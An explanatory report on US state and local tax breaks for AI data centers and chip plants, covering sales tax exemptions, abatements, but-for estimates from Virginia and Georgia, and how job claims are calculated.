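# Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers and Chip Plants: What They Cost and What They Deliver

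## What governments offer and why they compete

State and local governments in the United States compete for large industrial projects by cutting the owner's taxes or by supplying money, land, roads or cheap power. AI data centers and computer chip factories, known as fabs, are among the projects they compete for hardest. Officials defend the offers by citing jobs and new tax revenue. Critics say that many of the projects would come anyway and that the incentives have grown out of proportion to the jobs.

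Most states offer tax breaks for data centers. *Data Centers* (McWard, 2026), a briefing for the National Conference of State Legislatures, counts 38 states with a tax incentive written for data centers. *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that wants the breaks repealed, counts 40 under a looser definition that includes special utility rates and income tax credits. Virginia gave up $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) reports an official estimate that Georgia will give up $2.5 billion in state and local sales tax in 2026. Both figures are far above the states' forecasts.

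### The buildings and what they cost

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process information. An AI data center relies on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that cost more than ordinary processors and use several times as much electricity. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the building needs chillers. Its owner also installs batteries and generators in case the grid fails.

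A data center for one of the big cloud companies starts at about $1 billion, according to Walczak's *State Taxation of Data Centers*, a study for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors broad and neutral taxes. Large AI projects easily exceed $5 billion, and Meta broke ground on a $10 billion one in Louisiana. Most of the money goes to equipment. In Walczak's model of a $1 billion site, the building shell costs $225 million and the equipment $775 million, three quarters of it for servers and chips. The shell and the electrical gear can last more than twenty years, but servers last five or six years in ordinary cloud computing and often only three in AI sites. Because of this replacement schedule, which the industry calls the refresh cycle, a $5 billion site can spend more than $1 billion a year on new equipment.

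A hyperscale data center is a very large facility that a cloud or AI company, such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, builds to run its own computing. The owner of a colocation data center leases space and power to other companies, which often bring their own servers. The difference matters for tax law because a colocation landlord buys the chillers, while the tenants may buy the most expensive equipment. States do not agree on how to handle this, according to Walczak's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (2026), a fifty-state survey for the National Taxpayers Union, which advocates lower taxes. Texas limits its exemption to buildings with a single tenant. Michigan exempts most colocation centers automatically and makes single-tenant owners apply. Pennsylvania allows a data center 25 years of exemption but a colocation tenant 10.

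### The forms of support

The most expensive state tax break is usually the exemption from sales and use taxes. Sales tax applies to goods bought in the state. Use tax is the same charge on goods bought elsewhere and brought in, so a company cannot avoid tax by ordering its servers from another state. The exemption covers servers, racks, cooling systems, generators and often construction materials, and in some states electricity.

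At the $1 billion model site, the exemption saves the owner $58.3 million in the first year, the tax on $775 million of equipment at the average combined state and local rate of 7.52 percent. After that, the owner replaces roughly $128 million of equipment a year, most of it servers on a five-year cycle, and saves about $9.7 million annually. If the servers lasted only three years, as at many AI sites, the annual saving would be about $15.5 million.

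The exemption is automatic for manufacturers. The buyer of a factory machine gives the seller a certificate and pays no tax. According to a 2023 article in Tax Notes, data center programs generally require the owner to invest in a new project and qualify beforehand, and they usually last 10 to 20 years. Only New York and West Virginia exempt every data center without conditions. The table, drawn from Walczak's survey, gives the terms for qualifying in five of the largest markets.

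| State | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $150 million | 50 | Program runs to June 2035 |
| Texas, state tax only | $200 million | 20 | 10 or 15 years |
| Texas, state and local tax | $500 million | 40 | 20 years |
| Illinois | $250 million over five years | 20 | Up to 20 years |
| Georgia, counties above 50,000 people | $250 million | 25 | Program ends in 2031 |
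| Ohio | $100 million over three years | None; annual payroll of $1.5 million | Negotiated; new approvals on hold since May 2026 |

A $1 billion site meets every investment minimum in the table. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) calls approval "virtually automatic" because legislators wrote most of the thresholds when data centers were far smaller. Its publisher, Good Jobs First, is a watchdog group that tracks subsidies and campaigns to end this one. Ohio is the main exception among the large markets, because a state board there decides each case and can grant half the exemption or none. Fabs seldom need a special program of this kind because they make a physical product, so in most states the general exemption for manufacturers covers their machinery.

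When a state certifies a data center, the certificate typically exempts it from the county's and city's share of the sales tax too, without a vote by local officials. Georgia's local governments stand to lose $1.1 billion this way in 2026, according to AutoInformed's summary of a later Good Jobs First study. Texas waives the local share only for its largest projects.

A property tax abatement reduces the local tax on a project's land, buildings or equipment for a set number of years. In most places, a city, county or local development authority negotiates it for each project under state law. Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* reports that Iowa and Montana enacted statewide abatements, while Indiana and Mississippi authorized cities and counties to negotiate their own. Georgia's development authorities regularly waive the tax on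 equipment for up to ten years. In Walczak's model, Atlanta therefore collects nothing on a new site's equipment in the first year and about $3.8 million a year once the site is established and the abatement has ended. Some abatements last much longer. Fortune (2026) reported a Good Jobs First estimate that an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, received a 50-year abatement worth $4 billion.

Some local governments replace property tax with a negotiated payment in lieu of taxes. In a common arrangement, a public development authority takes title to the site, which removes it from the tax roll, and leases it back to the company. Ordinary property tax would rise when the company filled another hall with servers, but a fixed payment rises only if the contract provides for it.

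Governments award cash grants case by case. Grants matter more for chip plants than for data centers, especially since the federal CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered them to chip makers. A transferable tax credit works much like a grant, because a company that owes too little tax to use the credit can sell it to one that owes more. In 2024, New Jersey authorized $500 million of these credits for large AI projects, but it is not currently taking applications.

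Local governments may also provide land free or below market price, and build the roads, water mains and fiber lines that a site needs. They may negotiate this help with one company, or build the infrastructure before any company has committed. New Albany, Ohio, had already laid fiber-optic cable in its business park to attract technology firms when Amazon chose the park for its data centers.

A very large customer negotiates its own discounted power rate with the utility, and LeRoy and Tarczynska note that the value of the discount is often secret. State regulators generally have to approve a private utility's special rates, while a city-owned utility answers to local officials. Most published totals for data center incentives cover only the state sales tax program. They omit power discounts, land, roads and local abatements, so a resident adding up the public cost of one project has to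 ask for each of these separately.

### From site search to public vote

Early talks are confidential because a company is usually considering several sites and does not want landowners to raise their prices or competitors to learn its plans. Officials sign nondisclosure agreements that bar them from revealing the project's owner or terms, and they refer to the project by a code name. The formal applicant is often an unfamiliar new subsidiary. Commissioners in Richland Parish, Louisiana, approved tax breaks in July 2024 for Laidley LLC, a Delaware company that turned out to be an affiliate of Meta.

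Before Ohio suspended new approvals, Bloomberg Tax traced the state's procedure for granting incentives. A company first contacts JobsOhio, the state's economic development agency. JobsOhio reviews the project, negotiates in private, and recommends an incentive to the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, a five-member board appointed by the governor and legislature. The terms become public only at that point, and the name on the agenda may not identify the company. Amazon's 2014 agreement was approved under the name Vadata, Meta's in 2017 under Sidecat, and Google's in 2018 under Montauk Innovations.

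In December 2025 the board heard short presentations from development officials and unanimously approved incentives for a range of companies. Crusoe Energy Systems, which planned to invest about $444 million in Springfield and create 20 jobs, received a ten-year, 50 percent sales tax exemption. A regional development official told the board that the exemption was a "major factor" in Crusoe's choice of Ohio over Minnesota, Texas, California and Wyoming. California taxes data center equipment at the full rate, so Crusoe cannot have required an exemption in every state on that list.

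The county or city votes separately on any local abatement, often alongside the zoning decision, while the power contract goes through the utility. A council may therefore be voting on one part of a package when the other parts are already settled or it cannot see them.

### Why each government bids

Suppose a company will build in one of two similar states, and the site would yield $20 million a year in property and other taxes plus $10 million in sales tax on equipment. If neither state exempts the equipment, each has an even chance of collecting $30 million, worth $15 million on average. If only one exempts it, that state gets the site and collects $20 million, and the other collects nothing. If both exempt it, each has an even chance of collecting $20 million, worth $10 million on average. Each state therefore does better by offering the exemption, whether the other refuses ($20 million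 against $15 million) or offers one too ($10 million against nothing). When both offer it, each can expect $10 million a year instead of $15 million, and the company keeps the $10 million it would have paid in sales tax. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had agreed to abstain.

A tax break can change where a company builds only if the competing sites are otherwise similar. If one site has a decisive advantage in power, land or network connections, the company would choose it anyway, so the government there gives up revenue and gets nothing in return.

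The history of the exemption partly fits the pattern. Northern Virginia had a commanding lead in data centers because the early commercial internet grew up there, and companies wanted to be near its cables. But by the late 2000s, Walczak writes, it was losing projects to North Carolina and other states that waived some of the tax. Virginia's legislature passed its own exemption, projects came back, and other states copied it. Walczak takes this as proof that taxes matter. By the same account, competition from neighboring states also led Virginia to give up revenue despite its strong natural advantages.

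Once most states offer the exemption, states face pressure to keep it. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data center practice at the real estate firm JLL, told Fortune (2025) that a state without one is "often a nonstarter" for hyperscale companies. JLL does business in these projects, so he has an interest in the answer. According to an analysis of Georgia's exemption for the State of Georgia, incentives may not be the primary factor in the choice of a site, but repealing one can signal a poor business climate. Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio cited competition with other states as a reason for vetoing a repeal in 2025. Still, CBPP found that eight states passed limits in their 2026 sessions, and Maine repealed its breaks outright.

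American legislators also feel pressure to offer tax breaks because tax law is the part of a company's decision they can change quickly. They can do nothing about the climate and little, in the short run, about the grid. In addition, the level of government that gains from a tax break is often not the one that pays for it. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers supply almost 45 percent of county revenue from 3 percent of the land. A county in that position has good reason to defend an exemption whose cost falls mainly on the state budget.

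### Whether a sales tax exemption is a subsidy

Walczak argues that exempting data center equipment from sales tax is not a subsidy. His papers for the Tax Foundation and the National Taxpayers Union make the same argument, so they should not count as two independent findings. *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (Michel, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, takes the same position. Economists broadly agree that a sales tax should fall once, on the final consumer. If a cereal maker rents computing to run its factory and the state taxes the servers, the computing company charges more and the cereal costs more to make. The shopper then pays a hidden tax in the price of the box, and the state may charge sales tax again on top of that. Tax specialists call this pyramiding.

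Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 automatically exempt manufacturing machinery. Texas forgoes $11.5 billion a year through its manufacturing exemption, and few people there call it a giveaway. By the same reasoning, servers are production equipment, and exempting them treats data centers like factories, though with more paperwork.

LeRoy and Tarczynska note that a data center company is the end user of its machines and building materials, and end users normally pay sales tax. A special statute exempts this one industry, and the company promises investment or jobs in return. They argue that such an agreement meets the definition of a tax abatement in Statement 77 of the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting rules for state and local governments. If they are right, governments that follow those rules must disclose the lost revenue in their annual financial reports.

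Much of the disagreement is about which businesses to compare data centers with. Their tax treatment looks ordinary compared with a factory's, but favorable compared with that of an insurance office, which pays sales tax on its computers in most states. Walczak would exempt the insurance office too, and he acknowledges that every state's sales tax falls short of the ideal by taxing some business purchases. His argument therefore supports reforming the sales tax in general better than it supports the claim that data centers now get only what every business gets.

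Critics also object that much of what data centers produce escapes sales tax too. Many states do not tax cloud services sold to businesses, and users pay no tax on free services such as search engines. If the equipment is also exempt, some of this activity bears no sales tax at any stage. Walczak replies that the business services go into producing goods that the state does tax, and that free services are only about 15 percent of output, a figure he inferred from shares of network traffic and calls imprecise.

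None of this applies to the other forms of support. Walczak calls targeted property tax abatements "difficult to justify", and a cash grant is a subsidy by any definition.

The benchmark a budget analyst uses depends on the word. The model site's exemption counts as a loss of $58.3 million in its first year if taxing the equipment is normal, and as no loss if exempting it is normal. The treasury collects the same amount either way, and a legislature with a budget gap can still ask how much taxing servers would raise. Reason Foundation's *Texas’ data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* disputes the claim that the Texas breaks cost over $3 billion a year, arguing that repeal would probably drive some projects out of the state, taking their tax revenue with them. Whether companies would leave doesn't depend on what the exemption is called.

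## Judging whether the project would come without the tax break

Some companies that receive a tax break would have built in the same place without it. The but-for share is the share of subsidized investment that came only because of the subsidy. The name comes from the claim that a company would not have built there "but for" the tax break. If a program supports ten data centers of equal size and three would otherwise have gone elsewhere, its but-for share is 30 percent.

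The share of projects that came because of the tax break affects both what a program brings in and what it costs. Suppose a state waives $10 million of sales tax on each of ten data centers, and each one pays the state $3 million in other taxes. The state's accounts show $100 million of forgone revenue whatever the share is. If the share is 90 percent, the state gains $27 million in other taxes from the nine data centers that came because of the exemption. It loses no sales tax on those nine, because without the exemption they would have bought their servers for a site in another state. It loses $10 million on the tenth, for a net gain of $17 million. If the share is 30 percent, the state gains $9 million from three data centers and loses $70 million on the seven that would have come anyway, for a net loss of $61 million. An official can fairly credit the exemption with the jobs at nine data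 centers in the first case but only three in the second.

Analysts can't observe the share directly because they can't see what a company would have done on other terms. They infer it from costs, comparisons between places, or what companies tell them. Their estimates range from zero to 90 percent.

### What researchers found about ordinary incentives

Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of American tax breaks and grants to individual firms. He concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the firms that receive them, and that at least three quarters would have made a similar decision anyway.

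Bartik grouped the estimates by the likely direction of their bias, and an Upjohn Institute summary gives the median for each group. Most of the estimates probably overstate the effect, and their median is 23.5 percent. The median is zero for those that probably understate it and 3.4 percent for those with no obvious bias. The median of all the estimates is 12.7 percent.

*Findings of peer-reviewed research*, from Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), includes examples of how studies can overstate or understate an incentive's effect. Chirinko and Wilson found that some firms cut staff while they waited for a state job credit to begin, and this accounted for about a third of the credit's apparent effect on employment. An analyst who ignored the waiting would overstate the credit's effect. Studies of whole counties can understate the effect of subsidies to a few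 firms, because the subsidies are small relative to the county's economy and a real effect may not show up.

Companies' statements about incentives can also differ from their behavior. In Kansas, Jensen compared firms that received a job subsidy with similar firms that did not, and found no effect on employment. Yet about 20 percent of firms told him they would have hired fewer people without the subsidy. Companies have an interest in reporting that incentives work, so comparisons of their behavior deserve more weight than surveys.

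According to the Upjohn Institute, the average incentive package isn't worth its cost if 3.4 percent of the projects receiving it would not have come otherwise, but it yields a slight net benefit if that share is 12.7 percent. The break-even share lies somewhere in between.

Bartik's range covers incentives of typical size, and a larger incentive should change more location decisions. Data center exemptions are large compared with a site's running costs, so Virginia's evaluators arrived at a far higher estimate.

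### Virginia's estimate of 90 percent

The best-known high estimate comes from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), for which economists at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center did the analysis. They estimated that the exemption saved data centers about $400 million between fiscal years 2010 and 2017, equal to 21 percent of the same data centers' operating costs over 20 years. They then applied a scale that Bartik had developed from incentives across the country, which assigns a but-for share based on an incentive's size relative to operating costs. On that scale, 21 percent corresponds to a but-for share of up to 90 percent.

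The estimate is therefore based on one ratio and uses no data on where data centers actually went. JLARC acknowledged that it left out other reasons for choosing a site and that nobody can verify executives' motives. The omission matters especially in Northern Virginia, which already had dense fiber, fairly cheap power and the federal government as a nearby customer. Although JLARC wrote "up to 90 percent", it used 90 percent to calculate jobs and revenue. On that assumption, the state recovered 72 cents in tax for every dollar it waived. With a share of 30 percent, the same calculation would give about 24 cents.

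JLARC also found that companies announced more data center jobs and investment after Virginia opened the exemption to colocation tenants, and again after it extended the program to 2035. But cloud computing was growing quickly in the same years, and JLARC called the pattern only suggestive. By its count, data centers that used the exemption accounted for 72 percent of the announced investment. The rest apparently came from companies that did not use it.

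### Georgia's estimate of 30 percent

Georgia's first evaluation, in 2022, also used 90 percent. Its researchers took the figure from JLARC because Georgia's program was too new to supply its own data, so the two estimates are not independent. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025), of the University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government, replaced it with 30 percent. By then they had state records on 34 data centers that had used or applied for the exemption, and a commercial database of every data center in the country.

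The researchers used a fixed effects regression, which compares each place with its own past, so permanent differences between places, such as location or climate, do not affect the comparison. They also adjusted for factors that change from year to year, including electricity prices, the supply of workers, wages and competing exemptions in neighboring states. They attributed the growth that these factors did not explain, equal to 30 percent of Georgia's data center activity, to the exemption.

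This is better evidence than JLARC's ratio because it is based on what companies did. But the database did not record employment, so Justice and Shepherd estimated it from each building's floor area. This kind of regression also can't control for unmeasured influences that change over time, such as how quickly a utility can connect large customers. Justice and Shepherd give a single figure without a margin of error, and 20 or 40 percent might fit the data nearly as well.

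The same researchers found that the share of activity caused by an exemption can fall. In *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, written for Minnesota, Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimated that share at 50 percent in 2013 and 24 percent in 2024. They attribute the decline to neighboring states that adopted exemptions or made theirs easier to get. They define "but for" as the activity that would have occurred without the exemption, yet their percentages measure the activity that the exemption caused, so readers of such evaluations should check which of the two a figure measures.

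Companies draw the opposite conclusion from the spread of exemptions, arguing that a state now needs one more than before. Both arguments can be right, because a state gains no advantage by matching its neighbors but is harmed if it alone withdraws its exemption. A legislature considering repeal needs to know the effect of withdrawing, but past data include few repeals because states mostly adopted or widened exemptions until 2026. Georgia's 30 percent could therefore understate what the state would lose if it repealed its exemption while its neighbors kept theirs.

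### How Georgia published the wrong job numbers

When Georgia's state auditors first announced the results, they left out the share of data center activity that depended on the tax exemption. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary released on Christmas Eve 2025, credited the exemption with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 jobs in data center operations. Those were Justice and Shepherd's totals for all data center activity in the state in 2025, including jobs at suppliers and in local shops. Justice and Shepherd had labeled the totals "Gross activity" and estimated that 70 percent of that activity would have occurred without the exemption.

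In January 2026 the auditors corrected the summary. They counted only 30 percent of each job total, which gave 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operations jobs, and cut the economic value attributed to construction from $3.4 billion to $1.0 billion. GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that the department did not explain the error and that the job table in the university's report still showed the larger figures. Anyone quoting that table would need to take 30 percent of its figures to avoid the same error.

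The corrected summary has a different problem, which makes the exemption look worse. The auditors discount the benefits by 70 percent but still count all $474.2 million of waived state tax as a loss. If 30 percent of the investment came only because of the exemption, the state could have collected just the tax on the other 70 percent, about $332 million. Subtracting the $41.5 million of other state tax from the attracted projects still leaves a net loss of about $290 million, compared with $433 million on the auditors' method. Justice and Shepherd acknowledge that the true amount of forgone revenue depends on the but-for share, but their tables don't adjust for this.

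### Washington's exemption without new buildings

Washington State's legislative auditor checked how companies had used a tax exemption for data centers in King, Pierce and Snohomish counties, the urban area around Seattle. The Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026) found that none had built a new data center with it. Four owners' and six tenants' certificates had gone to refurbishment projects, saving the companies an estimated $42.4 million in tax between 2023 and 2026. The companies reported 53 new permanent jobs and nearly 300 temporary construction jobs.

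The exemption therefore attracted no new buildings. The auditor's finding does not show whether the owners would have refurbished their existing buildings without the exemption. They already had buildings in the area, which suggests that many would have, although some might have delayed the work or sent the new servers to another state. The exemption also gave the Seattle area no advantage over Quincy, a data center hub in rural Washington where, by Walczak's calculations, a large site pays no sales tax on its equipment either.

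The auditor advised the legislature to let the program expire. In 2026, legislators had already limited it to new construction and excluded replacement servers. The auditor expects those limits to make new construction under the program even less likely, which implies that companies care about the tax on replacements.

### How taxes weigh against power, land and fiber

Companies usually consider subsidies only after they have a short list of sites, according to Justice and Shepherd. They first rule out regions prone to hurricanes, floods and earthquakes, then look for roads, water lines and fiber. Electricity matters most because it makes up about three quarters of a typical data center's operating expenses. Donnellan (2026), an analyst at Uptime Institute, which sets reliability standards for data centers, similarly writes in *End of tax breaks could redraw US data center map* that operators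 put power, land, connectivity and permitting time first. But when two sites are comparable, tax incentives often determine which one they choose.

Data center representatives told JLARC in 2019 that incentives were among their top four factors in choosing a site, and all of them said the exemption had tipped the balance between sites with similar costs. The share of projects that would not have come without the exemption therefore depends largely on how often the finalist sites have similar costs, which cannot be determined from the industry's statements.

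Walczak's study for the Tax Foundation compares the taxes on the same $1 billion data center in 12 locations, assuming annual revenue of $220 million and a pre-tax profit of 15 percent, or $33 million. The table gives state and local taxes in eight of the locations. "Established" means a site that replaces its equipment on a regular schedule.

| Location | First year | Each year once established |
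|---|---|---|
| Charlotte, North Carolina | $2.2 million | $3.8 million |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | $8.3 million | $6.8 million |
| Columbus, Ohio | $7.9 million | $7.9 million |
| Atlanta, Georgia | $7.4 million | $11.2 million |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | $18.6 million | $12.0 million |
| Irving, Texas | $15.2 million | $12.6 million |
| Elk Grove, Illinois | $19.4 million | $19.4 million |
| Santa Clara County, California | $86.8 million | $22.1 million |

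Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, is the only one of the 12 locations that charges sales tax on the equipment. The tax comes to $72.7 million in the first year and $12.0 million a year afterwards. Without it, an established site there would owe about $10 million a year, less than in Atlanta, so the sales tax accounts for most of California's disadvantage. For a company choosing between otherwise equal sites, a difference of $12 million on a profit of $33 million is large enough to affect the choice.

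Other rows of the table are evidence that companies don't simply follow low taxes. An established site costs $8 million a year more in Loudoun County than in Charlotte, mainly because Loudoun taxes servers as property, yet Loudoun remains at the center of the world's largest data center market. Walczak accepts that Loudoun and Silicon Valley attract data centers despite high taxes because of their existing advantages, but he cites growth in Nebraska, North Carolina and Wyoming as evidence that taxes matter. Cheap land and power could also explain some of that growth, and his model can't separate their effects from those of taxes because it assumes the same revenue and electricity use everywhere.

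Walczak's figures allow a rough comparison between the sales tax exemption and power prices. The model site uses about 280 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs it $2.8 million a year. At the average sales tax rate, the exemption saves an established site $9.7 million a year. To offset that, a rival site without the exemption would need power about three and a half cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper, which is a large gap for an industrial customer.

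Delay is more expensive than either. The model site earns about $18 million of revenue a month, so the $58.3 million that the exemption saves in the first year equals a little over three months of revenue. A company saves some operating costs while it waits, so the exemption would make up for a somewhat longer delay, but not for a two-year wait for a power line. Getting connected a year earlier than in a rival state is worth more to the company than a tax break.

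State incentives look small relative to the investment, at least for the biggest companies. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright assembled data on about 1,500 data centers for Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a study mainly of local jobs. State incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers and 62 percent in counties with colocation data centers. Bahar and Wright conclude that power, land and fiber determine where hyperscale data centers are built, and that subsidies may matter more to colocation owners, whose buildings create fewer jobs. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though this conclusion does little to help them keep the exemptions.

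The 2 percent is a ratio, and Bahar and Wright did not test whether incentives changed where companies built. No state's sales tax rate is anywhere near 62 percent, so an exemption alone could not equal that share of everything companies spend on a site. The comparison probably leaves out much of the equipment tenants bring, but it still fits JLARC's finding that colocation landlords and their tenants made up 149 of the 159 users of Virginia's exemption in 2017.

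Virginia's own figures fall between JLARC's 21 percent and the 2 percent in hyperscale counties. According to the state's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), companies reported a tax benefit of $1.94 billion in fiscal year 2025, which is 4 percent of their total investment of $48.6 billion and just under 6 percent of the $33.2 billion of exempt equipment alone. The benefit is higher than the $1.6 billion that Brookings gives for the same year, perhaps because it includes the local share of the tax. Advocates can choose the percentage that suits their argument, so officials should ask what total it is a share of.

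### The industry's reply

Companies object that comparing the tax with construction cost leaves out most of the tax, because the owner pays it again each time it replaces the servers. On Walczak's $1 billion site, a 6 percent tax would cost $46.5 million on the first set of equipment and about $35 million each time the owner replaced all the servers. If that happened every five years, the tax would total roughly $150 million over 20 years, or 15 percent of the original investment.

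The arithmetic is right, so 2 percent probably understates the exemption's value to an owner. The owner would also spend about $1.7 billion on the replacement servers, though, so the tax would still be 6 percent of the purchase price. Later tax payments also count for less in a decision made today. The recurring tax strengthens the case that an exemption can decide between two similar sites, but it does little to show that a company would give up a site with power and fiber for one without them.

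The industry's other point is that rivals exempt the same equipment. Most states have data center incentives, so a company can avoid one state's tax by building in many others. When JLARC studied the subject again in 2024, industry representatives unanimously said that letting Virginia's exemption expire would hurt the state, News-Press NOW reported. Walczak adds that California companies have put more of their data centers in other states than the wish to spread them out geographically would explain. California's land and electricity are also expensive, so it is unclear how much of this is due to the tax.

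Rival states' exemptions are less secure than they were. In June 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026) counted about two dozen states considering whether to roll theirs back. A company that leaves one state over its tax could face the same tax in the next when it replaces its servers, which it will do several times over the life of the building. Donnellan expects the effect of a repeal to depend on the market. Established markets such as Virginia may be able to cut incentives, but the choice is harder for emerging markets because they have less infrastructure to attract companies without them.

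### Testing one company's claim

A but-for share describes a whole program. For a single project the answer is yes or no, and it depends on the gap between the company's costs at the local site and at its best alternative. Suppose that the local site would cost a company $40 million more over 20 years, after counting any tax break at the alternative. A local tax break of $60 million then brings the project, and so would one of $45 million. If the local site is already cheaper, the tax break changes nothing. If the gap is $100 million, $60 million is not enough and the company goes elsewhere. Officials rarely know the gap, but the company has compared the sites and can be asked for the comparison. These questions help to estimate it:

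1. What did the company do before it asked for the tax break? If it has bought the land, signed a power contract or started work, it has probably chosen the site. An option to buy land means less, because a company can hold options in several places.
2. Which specific site is the alternative, and when could it get power? The name of another state is not enough. Officials should ask for the county, the utility and a connection date.
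3. What would the company pay for power, land, fiber and taxes at each site over the same number of years? A comparison that lists only taxes leaves out the larger costs.
4. Does the alternative offer the same tax break, and for how long? Crusoe's list of rivals to Ohio included California, which taxes the equipment in full.
5. Is this a new campus or an addition to one the company already owns? An owner with buildings, substations and fiber in place has more to lose by going elsewhere, though it can still put its next campus in another state.
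6. Who will use the building? A colocation owner whose customers need to be close by has fewer places to go than a company training AI models, which can usually do that work far from its users.
7. Would the company come for less? In 2019 JLARC itself recommended that Virginia study whether it could reduce its exemption without slowing the industry's growth.

A threat to leave is more likely to be real if the company can show a rival site where it controls the land, has a written commitment for power by a similar date, and would face similar total costs. The threat is also more credible in a place with no data centers yet, where the company gives up little by leaving. Officials have reason to suspect a bluff if the company won't identify the rival site even in confidence, if power there would arrive years later, or if the company has told investors or contractors that it will build locally.

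It is not always clear whether a tax break changed a company's decision. In 2009 Apple was choosing between North Carolina and Virginia for a data center, and North Carolina at first seemed the likely winner, according to Justice and Shepherd. When Apple indicated that it preferred Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple built there. Apple may really have changed its mind until the tax break won it back, or it may have already settled on North Carolina and seen a chance to pay less. The events fit both explanations equally well. Legislators might have been able to tell which was true by comparing costs at the two sites, but they would have had to ask for that comparison before they voted.

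## Counting the jobs

The jobs figure in a company's announcement may include three groups of workers. Construction workers put up the buildings and then leave. Technicians, engineers and security guards work at the site for as long as it operates. Suppliers' staff and people in local shops and restaurants have work partly because the site and its workers spend money. An auditor can count the workers at a site from payroll records, but economists have to estimate the jobs elsewhere, because a restaurant owner doesn't know which waiters owe their jobs to a data center. The largest claims about data center jobs consist mostly of these estimates.

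### Jobs at the site

A typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, about half of whom work for contractors. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state auditor JLARC, takes these figures from company representatives. The jobs tend to pay well. Construction of one building takes 12 to 18 months, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak.

The peak overstates the amount of construction work because electricians, roofers and ironworkers work on site at different times. If the average is half the peak and the building takes 15 months, construction provides about 940 job-years, where a job-year is one year of work for one person. The 50 permanent workers provide 1,000 job-years over 20 years. On these assumptions, almost half of the total job-years come from the 15 months of construction.

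Larger sites employ more people, but not in proportion to their size. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), an early draft of the research that Brookings published, reports that a hyperscale campus usually costs $500 million to $2 billion and has 50 to 200 operations staff. Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, cost more than $2.5 billion, had over 1,300 construction workers at the peak and created more than 300 operations jobs, according to an excerpt from Bahar and Wright in the magazine Site Selection. Revelio Labs' *Not all data centers are created equal* reports that colocation companies employ far more workers per square foot than hyperscale companies, but their campuses are much smaller.

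A given number of jobs matters more in a small place than in a large one. De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, expects 150 to 200 jobs from data centers, its mayor told Straight Arrow for *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*. That would be a noticeable gain for the town if residents got the jobs, but it would add at most 0.2 percent to employment in a metropolitan county with 100,000 jobs.

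Most of the large state programs require between 20 and 50 jobs, which is about what a single building employs. The requirement gives companies little reason to hire more people than they otherwise would.

JLARC estimated that the data center industry contributes 74,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in labor income a year in Virginia. That total includes jobs elsewhere in the economy. Most of it comes from construction, so most of the jobs would end if companies stopped building new data centers, even if every existing one stayed open.

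### How a model turns spending into jobs

Consultants usually estimate jobs elsewhere in the economy with an input-output model, which converts spending into total jobs using fixed multipliers for suppliers and household spending. IMPLAN is the best-known commercial version. The example below applies the method to the $1 billion site in Walczak's tax model, which has a $225 million building and $775 million of equipment. The ratios are round numbers chosen for illustration.

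1. The analyst enters the $225 million as construction spending in the state. If each $225,000 of construction employs one person for a year, the direct effect is 1,000 job-years.
2. Builders buy concrete, trucking and engineering services. If the multiplier for suppliers is 0.4, this adds 400 job-years, which economists call the indirect effect.
3. Builders' and suppliers' employees spend their wages on rent, groceries and haircuts. If the multiplier for household spending is 0.5, this adds 500 job-years, the induced effect.
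4. The analyst adds the three and reports that construction will support 1,900 jobs.

The arithmetic is sound, but each input can inflate the job count. The most important input is the share of the money that stays in the state. Most servers and chips come from outside the state, often from abroad, so buying the $775 million of equipment creates few local jobs. An analyst who entered the whole $1 billion as local construction would report more than 8,400 jobs instead of 1,900.

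The word "jobs" can mislead too, because the model's results are in job-years. If construction and supply took two years, 1,900 job-years would mean an average of about 950 people at work. A report that adds up five years of construction jobs can count the same electrician five times.

Analysts who use input-output models also assume that each new job at a data center is a new job for the region, because the models estimate gross effects, Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*. But a builder may hire electricians away from a hospital project, which then takes longer or doesn't start. This is a bigger problem when builders are competing for workers. Revelio Labs' *Data centers are spreading the AI boom beyond tech hubs* reports that demand for data center construction workers has risen by more than 430 percent since the launch of ChatGPT.

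Finally, the model assumes that the project is coming because of the tax break. Even then, if half of the 1,900 job-years would have gone to the same people on other projects, the net gain is 950. If only 30 percent of projects come because of the tax break, the share Georgia's auditors used to correct their job totals, the average gain per project falls to 285. Few analysts subtract the jobs that the state loses when it raises other taxes or cuts spending to cover the lost revenue.

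Input-output models can produce small job estimates. Hicks cites an estimate by Thompson (2019) that a data center in Sarpy County, Nebraska, would support 154 jobs a year during construction and 37 during operation. Hicks considers the analysis well done and notes that even these gross totals are less than a tenth of the gross effect of a Walmart Supercenter.

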